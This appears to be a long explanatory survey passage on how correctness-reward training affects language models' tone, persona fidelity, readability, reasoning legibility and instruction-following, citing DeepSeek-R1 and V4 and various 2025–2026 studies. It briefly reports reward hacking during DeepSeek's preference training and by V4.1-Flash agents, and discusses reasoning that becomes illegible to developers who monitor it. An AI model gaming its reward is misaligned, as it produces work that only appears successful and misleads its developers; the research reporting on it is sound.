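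The developers specified that, for general requests, the model should reason in short, conversational paragraphs and begin with the user's situation, including unstated needs. For the frightened patient, that would mean noticing the fear before working out the dose. DeepSeek thus taught the model to pay attention to the user through examples, without rewarding it for doing so.

General examples made up about 22% of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens, because they were much shorter than the mathematics and code examples. Nearly all the data consisted of single exchanges, which may limit the model in longer conversations, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

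Dev3 beat Dev2 on both preference tests and on AIME. Guo and colleagues credit the general examples for the rise on AlpacaEval, but the reasoning data was also new and DeepSeek restarted training from the pretrained weights, so this comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Dev3 still scored slightly below Dev1 on Arena-Hard, despite training on a far larger dataset.

DeepSeek-V3 shares R1's pretrained model but went through conventional supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on Arena-Hard. All three intermediate versions of R1 scored well below V3 on both tests.

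### Reward models for the last 400 steps

In the last training stage, R1 overtook DeepSeek-V3 on two preference tests, gaining 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, while its AIME score rose by only 1.7. Both preference gains were the largest from reinforcement learning. No other change between successive versions raised AlpacaEval as much, and only the change from R1-Zero to Dev1 raised Arena-Hard more. DeepSeek trained on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards for most of the stage's 1,700 steps, and added general prompts and reward models only in the final 400.

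DeepSeek published no checkpoint between the first 1,300 steps and the last 400. The earlier round of reasoning training had barely changed the preference scores, so the reward models probably account for most of the gain. But DeepSeek introduced them together with new prompts for writing, editing and role-playing, and published no run that changed only the prompts or only the reward.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, supplied the preferences. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. The developers kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to prefer longer replies. The reward model scored only R1's final reply,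 so that training for helpfulness would interfere less with the reasoning.

The judging prompt instructs DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer, look for mistakes in both responses, and consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. It also mentions creativity and missing information, but not tone or persona. The considerate reply to the patient might win because it reminds her to split the dose, or lose because the reassurance makes it longer.

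DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The model scored each response individually instead of comparing two, and it assessed the reasoning as well as the reply because either can contain harmful content. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its response received only that set's reward, so replies to helpfulness prompts received no safety reward.

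DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because its developers found that more steps with this kind of reward may lead to reward hacking. Their evidence is the run described earlier, in which the helpfulness reward rose as Codeforces performance fell. Reward hacking could explain this, but training on general prompts might also have weakened programming even if the replies were becoming more helpful. Only human ratings of those replies could distinguish the two explanations. The 400 steps did not undo the coding gains in the released R1, whose Codeforces rating was 2,029, up from Dev3's 1,746.

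Guo and colleagues say that for tasks without a reliable reward, they relied on human-annotated supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Stopping early limits both the damage from a flawed reward and how much the model can learn from it.

### How far to trust the preference scores

The rise in R1's Arena-Hard score in the last stage is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the 66,000 pairs using Arena-Hard's own judging prompt, so R1 was trained on a reward based on the test's criteria. A gain was therefore to be expected, even though the test used a different judge and different questions. R1's AlpacaEval score gives some independent support, since that test has its own prompt and the score rose even more. But GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests, and any preference it shares with DeepSeek-V3 would raise both scores even if people didn't like the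 replies more.

People compared the finished R1 with other models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous replies. In January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model from Google. The ranking used style control, a statistical adjustment intended to separate the effects of length, formatting and tone from those of content. It is therefore good evidence that people valued the content of R1's replies, but poor evidence about their style. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a ranking only for the final model, so human votes can't show which training stage made the difference.

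### DeepSeek's later reward designs

DeepSeek has since abandoned the kind of reward model it used for R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaces reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model, which reasons about a response before scoring it. The training data includes written criteria (rubrics) to guide the scoring.

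The policy also serves as the generative reward model, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it to judge answers alongside producing them. The developers report that this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Their description includes no example of a rubric for tone and no measured comparison with the older method. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that developers often document such practices only partially. Because the model grades its own work, if it fails to recognize that a reply is cold, it may write cold replies and score them highly.

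The other major change concerns how DeepSeek combines skills. R1's last stage mixed rewards for reasoning and general tasks in one run. For V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then trained a single student model to imitate them through on-policy distillation, which minimises

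sum over specialists of wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to specialist i. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning. It also gives much finer feedback than GRPO's single advantage for each response. But the specialists learned through GRPO, so the student can inherit any change in manner that they picked up along the way.

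DeepSeek kept the sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation for V4.1-Flash, a later model. Agents still engaged in reward hacking during training, according to the company's technical report, cited in TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro's writing directly. In Chinese creative writing, the model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.5% of comparisons of writing quality and 60.0% of comparisons of instruction following. It also won 62.7% of comparisons on everyday functional writing, which *DeepSeek-V4* attributes mainly to the fact that Gemini's stylistic preferences sometimes overrode the user's request. On the hardest prompts, which had complex constraints or several turns of conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4-Pro by 52.0% to 45.9%. Because these tests compare finished models, they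 don't show how much of V4's writing quality comes from the new rewards and how much comes from its larger pretrained model or its training examples.

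## Keeping to an assigned persona

Games, companion apps and training simulations often need a language model to speak as a particular character. Developers usually describe the character in the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. Persona fidelity is how closely the model keeps to that description. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems does not reward persona fidelity, so training on correctness alone could plausibly weaken it.

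### Reasoning and role-play in 2025

Feng, Dou and Kong tested 24 models on six role-playing benchmarks in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (February 2025), a few weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1. They compared ordinary models answering directly, ordinary models told to reason step by step first, and models trained to reason. They concluded that models trained to reason were unsuitable for role-play.

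In CharacterEval, one of the benchmarks, models play 77 characters and write their replies in Chinese. A learned reward model scores the replies on 12 qualities, including consistency, fluency and empathy. The last column below gives scores for models that DeepSeek "distilled" from R1 by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's responses.

| Model | Answering directly | Told to reason first | Distilled from R1 |
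|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 2.89 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 3.08 | 2.99 | 2.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2.96 | 3.04 | 2.69 |
| Llama, 70B | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.63 |

Every distilled model scored below the ordinary model of the same size. But DeepSeek made the distilled models without reinforcement learning, so these scores don't directly show the effect of a correctness reward. DeepSeek built the three smaller ones from pretrained models that lacked the conversational training of the models in the first column, so only the 70B row compares a model before and after distillation. In that row, the distilled model scored 0.27 points lower than the ordinary model, and telling the ordinary model to reason first lowered its score by 0.20. Much of the loss may therefore come from writing out an analysis just before speaking in character, and little from the change in the weights.

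To find out why reasoning hurt, Feng and colleagues read 50 cases per benchmark in which a 7B Qwen model did worse after reasoning. They blame "attention diversion", in which the model has to analyse and perform at once, and "linguistic style drift", in which the formal tone of the reasoning carries over into the character's speech. Since they looked only at failures, the cases can't show how common these problems are. On two of the six benchmarks, reasoning before responding helped more often than it hurt.

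R1 scored 2.32 on CharacterEval, below GPT-4 Turbo's 2.52. It fell furthest behind on fluency, but scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on empathy and on consistency with the character.

*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2025) soon contradicted the general conclusion. Two reasoning models led its role-playing benchmark, OpenAI's o3 in English with 43.98 and DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese with 73.38. The judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4.1 and gives 3 points if it is much better, 1 if it is somewhat better, half a point for a tie and nothing if it is worse. The final score is a percentage of the maximum, so a model that always tied would get about 17.

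Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off, which gives a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 14.80 to 27.27 in English and from 63.10 to 69.05 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4's English score barely changed. But in the Chinese tests, the Qwen3 models made more false statements about their characters when they reasoned. Qwen3-32B improved on both established and newly invented characters, but its advantage on the established ones grew, from about 4 points to about 12 in English. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws on what a model learned about famous characters in pretraining, at the expense of the profile in the prompt. That would matter to a company with its own persona, which would not appear in the pretraining data.

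Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, made the same comparison with seven models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, and found almost no effect. They tested 800 characters on four moral levels, from paragons to villains. Turning reasoning on left the average score for paragons at 3.23 and lowered the others by at most 0.05. Scores varied far more with the character's morals, falling from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains across all the models tested. Yi and colleagues attribute this drop to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a scheming queen into someone who shouts insults. A model can therefore lose a persona for reasons unrelated to correctness rewards.

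Switching reasoning on and off tests how reasoning affects a reply, but it can't show how the training changed the model, since both modes use the same trained weights.

### Comparing model families

Oh and colleagues proposed a "style competence filter", through which correctness training could favour some styles over others. To look for signs of it in released models, they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B to answer the MATH500 problems as a kindergartener who had just learned their numbers. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, chose Llama's answer as sounding more like a kindergartener in 50.2% of pairs and Qwen's in 33.0%, and called the rest ties. Qwen is four times as large but, unlike Llama, went through RLVR, so Oh and colleagues took the result as a sign that RLVR may weaken persona fidelity.

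The gap is a weak sign because the two models come from different companies and differ in pretraining data, size and every later stage of training, any of which could explain it. The test also favours models that are worse at maths, since a model that can solve the problem is more likely to do so and break character, however it learned to. When Llama was asked for the distance between two points, it replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10, and offered to help with something else. That reply fits the persona of a kindergartener very well but is useless as an answer.

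*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking when it tested models in simulated social situations lasting several turns, with personas drawn from real people's blogs. Qwen3-32B averaged 3.81 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.33. Qwen3-32B was also one of the three judges and played all the supporting characters, which may have helped it. But the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 3.36, almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B, so size may explain more of the difference than model family.

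At least one group has had to withdraw a claim based on this kind of comparison. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) originally argued that training models to reason made them worse at emotional support, partly because they gave too much advice. The evidence was that o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below ordinary chat models. The paper still reports this gap but no longer attributes it to reasoning, and it notes that chat models improved between 2024 and 2026.

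### The Persona Stability Score

Oh and colleagues were at first more interested in accuracy than in role-play. Users often open a prompt with something like "You are a mathematical expert", and the choice of persona can change how many problems a model gets right. To measure this, they ran each model under 16 personas and computed a Persona Stability Score (PSS):

PSS = accuracy under the worst persona / accuracy under the best persona

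Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 28.6% to 46.0% depending on the persona, which gives a PSS of about 0.62. A model whose accuracy never depended on the persona would score 1.

This kind of stability is usually desirable. If a hospital gives its assistant the persona of a brisk nurse or a chatty pharmacist, the patient's correct daily dose is 15 ml either way, and the hospital shouldn't have to check the arithmetic of every persona. But the two personas should sound different, and PSS doesn't measure how they sound. A model that ignored its persona and answered everyone in the same flat voice could get a perfect score.

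Even stable accuracy can be the wrong goal for some characters. The 16 personas include the kindergartener and one that is "dumb and lazy", and a model that played either faithfully would get many competition math problems wrong.

The formula behind the style competence filter also predicts that RLVR should raise PSS if training includes the personas, because accuracy rises most where it was low. If the warm and terse styles in the earlier example were personas, PSS would rise from 0.71 to 0.93 with β at 0.5. The score is less informative on very hard tests, because a model that solves nothing under one persona gets a PSS of 0 regardless of how it does under the other 15. This happened with the smallest Llama and Gemma models on AIME 2024.

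### Six versions of one model

To isolate the effect of training, Oh and colleagues then trained copies of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in several ways on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Their RLVR used GRPO with eight responses per group and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for format.

Oh and colleagues measured role-play with PersonaGym, a benchmark of five tasks in which a model answers questions in character. Their main measure is the persona consistency task, which checks whether the model keeps to its assigned identity when asked about it. The linguistic habits task covers tone, jargon and style. The other three tasks cover choosing actions that suit the persona, justifying them, and staying civil under provocation. Two LLM judges, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the answers.

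"PerMix" in the table means that the training prompts included personas. The MATH500 column gives average accuracy over the 16 test personas, as a percentage.

| Training | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | Mean of five tasks | MATH500 | PSS on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 2.44 | 2.76 | 42.5 | 0.619 |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 2.13 | 2.79 | 46.8 | 0.675 |
| SFT | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.39 | 34.6 | 0.805 |
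| PerMix-SFT, plain solutions | 2.88 | 2.41 | 2.50 | 34.2 | 0.880 |
| PerMix-SFT, solutions in character | 3.31 | 2.25 | 2.77 | 37.4 | 0.591 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 3.41 | 2.44 | 2.87 | 47.1 | 0.818 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered persona consistency from 3.19 to 3.06, a very small drop for which Oh and colleagues give no margin of error. All their PersonaGym task scores are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if two judges each gave each of 16 personas one whole-number score per task. In that case, the whole decline is four points across 32 ratings, and a few borderline verdicts could account for it.

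The score for linguistic habits fell from 2.44 to 2.13. This drop is more than twice as large and closer to what one would expect from the style competence filter, since that task is about voice. But scores on the other three tasks rose, and the average of all five went up slightly. On this evidence, correctness training may have made the model's characters sound more alike without making it worse at role-play overall.

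### Why supervised fine-tuning did more damage

SFT on the same arithmetic problems lowered persona consistency to 2.53, a drop about five times as large as the one RLVR caused. This is probably because SFT teaches the style of its examples as well as the method, and GSM8K's solutions are dry lines of arithmetic. RLVR uses no such examples and reinforces responses that the model wrote itself, more or less in its own voice. SFT also reduced accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH500, so some of the damage was not specific to persona.

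The two PerMix-SFT versions support this explanation. Both were trained on the same problems with the same kind of persona prompts, but one learned from GSM8K's plain solutions and the other from solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in character. Persona consistency was 2.88 with the plain solutions and 3.31 with the rewritten ones, so SFT can help or harm a persona depending on how the examples are written. The version that learned to answer persona prompts with plain solutions also had the highest PSS and the lowest average accuracy of the six models, which shows why PSS needs a second measure beside it.

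### Varying the persona during RLVR

PerMix-RLVR changes only the prompts. For each problem, Oh and colleagues added one of 25 personas, chosen at random, to the system prompt. The personas included a chef, a detective, a conspiracy theorist, a Zen master and a grandmother who calls the user "dearie". None of the 25 appeared in the tests. The reward still depended only on the answer, but persona consistency rose to 3.41, higher than both ordinary RLVR and the starting model, and linguistic habits returned to exactly their starting level.

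Oh and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLVR improves the model only in its default style, so a persona prompt moves it into styles that training never covered. PerMix-RLVR trains the model to answer correctly under many personas. GRPO's grouping probably helps too, because all eight responses to a prompt have the same persona, and training doesn't discourage a trait that the whole group shares.

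This protection fails if the responses that abandon the persona are more often correct. Oh and colleagues also say that their theory doesn't predict the PersonaGym results, because it covers only tasks whose correct answer is the same for every persona.

Sample answers to the distance problem illustrate the difference. After ordinary RLVR, the kindergartener talks about toy cars and counts steps along a number line, then applies the Pythagorean theorem and stops at √117, although the question required a simplified answer. After PerMix-RLVR, the child gets stuck at the square root, asks a friend who is good at maths, and reports the correct answer, 3√13. This comparison is only illustrative because it uses one sample from each model, and the RLVR version is still recognisably a child.

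PerMix-RLVR did not lower accuracy on GSM8K or MATH500. On AIME 2024 it averaged 3.8%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary RLVR, but that is a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

Oh and colleagues also had larger models write solutions in character and trained the small Llama on them. The small Llama scored 3.06 for persona consistency when trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B and 3.09 when trained on those from Llama-3.1-70B. If RLVR had seriously weakened Qwen's ability to play a character, one might expect the model trained on its solutions to score noticeably lower.

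### Staying in character over many turns

PersonaGym tests models on separate questions rather than in a long conversation, so these results don't show whether training on mathematics makes a character fade sooner than it otherwise would. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from the system prompt within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows and the model's attention spreads over more text.

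One way to measure whether a model keeps to its persona is to question it repeatedly. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model a fixed set of questions about its persona before the conversation starts and again before every turn, then checks whether the answers still mean the same thing. The questions are asked in a separate call, so they never become part of the conversation.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used consistency as a reward in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted language models to stand in for people when developers train or test tutors and counsellors. A common failure was that a simulated patient with depression cheered up completely after a few turns. They link this to RLHF, which trains models to be helpful and pleasant.

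They define three measures, each with an LLM judge that answers yes or no:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines that fit the persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict nothing the character said earlier.
- Q&A consistency is the share of questions about the persona for which the conversation so far implies the same answer as the description.

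In open-ended conversation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's lines were almost perfectly consistent with each other (0.99 for line-to-line consistency) but often departed from the persona it had been given (0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency).

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained this model to play three roles: a conversation partner with a life story, a student with one of 27 learning styles, and a patient with one of 100 mental health conditions. The other speaker, such as the teacher or therapist, stayed fixed. The judge scored every line for prompt-to-line consistency, given the conversation up to that point, and PPO used the scores as rewards. In new conversations of 10 to 60 turns, prompt-to-line consistency was higher than the starting model's by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. It stayed high as the conversations got longer. SFT did worse,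 as did KTO, which learns from existing examples marked good or bad.

The gains are on the same measure that served as the reward, so some of them could reflect the judge's biases. Human ratings also showed an improvement, which is reassuring, but they covered only ten conversations. The judge looks fairly dependable. Its verdicts on whether a patient's lines fitted the persona matched those of human raters 88% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 75% of the time.

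Unlike PerMix-RLVR, this approach rewards the persona directly, and it needs a language model to decide what counts as in character. Other work, such as *Character-R1* (2026), tries to make parts of role-play checkable by rule. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) also rewards the role. In its example of what happens without such a reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a fluent reply that suited the scene but contained little specific to the character. The trained model it was compared with also had a special template for its reasoning, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

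Training on good examples can also help a model keep its persona in long conversations. In simulations of civic meetings, *Point of Order* (2025) found that fine-tuned personas were less likely to deteriorate than personas defined only in a prompt. Some of the fine-tuned personas became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, perhaps because the growing transcript came to resemble the training data.

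A consistency reward treats the persona as fixed, although people's opinions and moods change, a drawback that Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. A simulated patient with depression shouldn't recover in three turns, but should be able to improve over sixty turns with a good therapist, and the reward may penalise any improvement.

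## Tone, readability and adapting to the user

Most people who use a language model never assign it a character, but they still want replies that are easy to read, suit the situation and follow their instructions. They also want the model to admit when it doesn't know something. The clearest evidence from controlled experiments is that a correctness reward can make a model worse at admitting this. The results for readability and instruction-following are more mixed, and the main comparison on tone doesn't test the effect of training.

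### Hard-to-read replies

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, emphasizing professional tasks, coding and mathematics. The following month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers at a town hall that the company had "screwed up" the model's writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Users had complained that the prose was unwieldy. Altman said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. We can't tell from his explanation whether rewards for correct answers made the writing worse or whether OpenAI simply spent less time on it.

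*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examines text from 14 models in casual chats, coding sessions and school essays. It looks for constructions that earlier research had linked to difficult reading. These include rare word pairs, stacks of three or more nouns, long distances between related words, and relative clauses that omit "that". It also counts nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("this asymmetry bites").

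All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word pairs and more of these inanimate subjects than human writers did. But the human writers for those two measures were American school students, and a well-read adult might also use more of both than the students did.

In a second comparison, which doesn't depend on the choice of human writers, Clark and colleagues used a translation model to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. If a construction becomes rarer while the meaning stays the same, the original model had a plainer way to say it. Most of the constructions became rarer, especially in chats and coding sessions. Some of the change must be due to translation software, which favours common wording whoever wrote the original. But that can't explain all of it, because text from the older Llama models changed very little when translated the same way.

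The most relevant result comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models that includes a pretrained version, a conventional assistant and a reasoning model, all of the same size. The effects were smallest in the pretrained version, larger in the assistant and largest in the reasoning model, where they were as large as in the frontier models. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes prose denser. But the reasoning model also learned from example responses and preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the correctness reward.

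Newer models sometimes write prose that is easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the margins of error did not overlap.

Clark and colleagues did not test whether people understood the text. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) comes closer by analyzing real conversations. In conversations about finance, a reply's length, information density and reading-ease score interacted in predicting whether users asked for clarification, so a standard readability score is a poor guide by itself. The analysis is correlational and doesn't cover how the models were trained.

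### A choice between two correct sentences

To test a possible cause of dense prose, Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Most of the events allowed two equally correct versions, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was

1 for a correct sentence in the right format − λ × number of tokens

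where λ sets the size of the length penalty. If both versions are correct and the short one saves Δ tokens, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β satisfies

new odds of the short version = old odds × e^(λΔ/β)

With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04, use of a short version that saves one token should rise from 50% to 56% when the length penalty per token (λ) is 0.01, and to 92% when it is 0.1. In the experiment, use of the short version did rise gradually with the length penalty. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model choose the short version almost every time. People vary between the short and long versions according to context.

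The habit also spread to phrases the training had not covered, such as "sure the door was locked" instead of "sure that the door was locked". It spread much less to unrelated grammar. Only one of four other constructions shifted ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only without the KL penalty.

These results isolate the effect of a length penalty, which many correctness rewards, such as R1-Zero's, don't include. Clark and colleagues suspect that rewards for mathematics and code, combined with limits on how much text a model can handle, have compressed the language of frontier models, but they could not observe how those models were trained.

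The control runs, which had no length penalty, may be better evidence about unrewarded qualities in general. When the KL penalty was removed too, the model's preference for the short version ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed, even though both versions earned the same reward. So chance pairings of style and reward don't always cancel out. One version probably became slightly more common by luck, and the model then sampled the other less often, which left fewer chances to reinforce it. The runs covered only three seeds and a choice between two good sentences, but they show that a style can drift a long way without being correlated with correctness.

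### Illegible reasoning

Readers may never see a model's reasoning, but developers rely on it to check what the model is doing. Some of this reasoning is very strange. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of GPT-5's reasoning in which stray quotation marks surround fragments such as "Ear illusions".

To see whether correctness rewards cause this kind of drift, the researchers trained small pretrained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers in some runs and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in others, with five random seeds for each. They then showed part of each model's reasoning, without the question, to three other small language models and asked them to guess the answer it would reach. The researchers considered the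 reasoning more legible the sooner these models could guess the answer.

Reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than SFT for Llama and Gemma, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this contrast to what each model had to learn. Qwen's first answer was already right 41% of the time, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving it. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at the start, so they had to find new ways of reasoning, which may have changed how they wrote. The comparison covers only three models, so other differences between the families could also explain the pattern.

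The drift also seems to have gone in different directions. Copies of Llama trained with different seeds were worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after SFT, and the same was true of copies of Gemma. Similarly, in the control runs of Clark and colleagues, the seed determined which version of a sentence survived.

The experiment compares reinforcement learning with SFT, not with the model before training, which weakens it as evidence of damage. SFT taught the models to imitate tidy solutions, so some of the gap may come from SFT improving their writing. Weak arithmetic could also be mistaken for strange language. After reinforcement learning, Llama solved only 23% of the problems, and in one example it confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

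Sullivan and Koller also offer proofs about language drift, which they define as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, including both reasoning and answer. SFT limits this drift because it penalises departures from a fixed set of examples, but a reward for the answer alone does not, since the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answer right. Another theorem holds that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn. They conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning legible without losing performance.

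That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the definition counts better answers as drift. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time, and a model copies their wording exactly but gets the answer right 99% of the time. Its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14

and this grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, although the model's reasoning is as readable as a person's. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a passage leads people to the wrong answer and a model to the right one, its meaning must have changed. But the model could also write different reasoning that is just as clear.

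Two experiments suggest that models can learn to reason more legibly with little loss of accuracy. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on reasoning puzzles and measured whether their written reasoning affected the answer, and whether a separate verifier could reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correctness raised accuracy but did not reliably improve either measure. Adding rewards for both measures improved them without lowering accuracy. A small amount of SFT beforehand also helped. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) taught Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, without a significant loss of accuracy on difficult mathematics. Neither result rules out a larger loss on problems that no model can yet solve, which are the problems Sullivan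 and Koller worry about.

### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EYT-Bench, which tests models in conversations of up to ten turns. A language model plays a user with a persona, a changing emotion and an intention that they may not state. At each turn, the model under test labels the user's emotion and intentions and, separately, writes a reply. An LLM judge then scores the reply for empathy, fit to the user's persona and natural conversation.

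Two of the 17 models, both from Google's Gemma 4 family, were tested with reasoning both on and off. The table gives results for users whose personas came from long conversations with assistants. The first two result columns show the percentage of turns labelled correctly, and the other three show the judge's scores out of 100.

| Model | Reasoning | Unstated intent | Emotion | Empathy | Persona fit | Natural conversation |
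|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | off | 30.4 | 13.8 | 69.5 | 94.8 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | on | 77.0 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 93.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | off | 27.8 | 14.1 | 66.7 | 94.3 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | on | 77.5 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 94.9 | 89.1 |

Reasoning made both models far better at identifying what the user felt and wanted, but the scores for their replies rose or fell by less than four points. With a second set of personas, made of structured demographic details, recognition improved less and reply scores again changed little.

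The design of the test partly explains how a model could become five times as good at naming an emotion without becoming more empathetic. The model labels the emotion in response to one prompt and writes the reply in response to another, which doesn't include the labels. It might correctly label a patient as frightened of her medicine and still write a reply that deals only with the dose.

The judge may also be too unreliable to detect a modest change in tone. When Gong and colleagues replaced it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 46 conversations, the average empathy score fell by 11 points, and the changes for individual models ranged from a fall of 61 to a rise of 31. Differences of two or three points between settings are small compared with these changes.

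This comparison, like the role-playing tests that switched reasoning on and off, measures the effect of thinking at run time, not of training.

A model could also become equally warm with everyone and keep the same average empathy score while suiting fewer of its users. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed 672 conversations in which people rated beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they perceived. People wanted much more empathy in distressing situations than when learning a skill, and perceived empathy correlated with satisfaction at 0.64.

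### Following the user's instructions

Some of what users want is easy to check. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) introduces MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a set phrase. A program checks whether each response follows them. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every added instruction in only 50.7% of the problems.

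That result describes released models, so it can't show why they failed to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues therefore trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves, some with a correctness reward and some with SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each version followed every instruction. The format reward was 0.1 for putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

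| Starting model | Before training | RL | RL with format reward | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

Reinforcement learning made all four models follow instructions less often, but for three of them the drop was between two and eight problems out of 420, which could be noise. Only Qwen2.5-7B fell substantially, from 67 problems to 44. SFT reduced that model's instruction-following more than reinforcement learning did, and SFT was also the more harmful of the two to personas in the experiments of Oh and colleagues. The format reward recovered most of the loss but made the model somewhat worse at mathematics. All four models started out poor at following instructions, so the experiment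 is weak evidence about a well-trained assistant. DeepSeek's Dev1 already followed instructions fairly well, and its score on an instruction-following test barely changed when DeepSeek trained it on reasoning problems.

Response length seems to affect instruction-following more than the correctness reward itself does. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the same correctness reward with different length limits and giving no reward to responses over the limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, instruction-following rose from 17.1% to 19.0%, while average mathematics accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, instruction-following fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The changes in instruction-following are small, but they went in opposite directions under the same reward.

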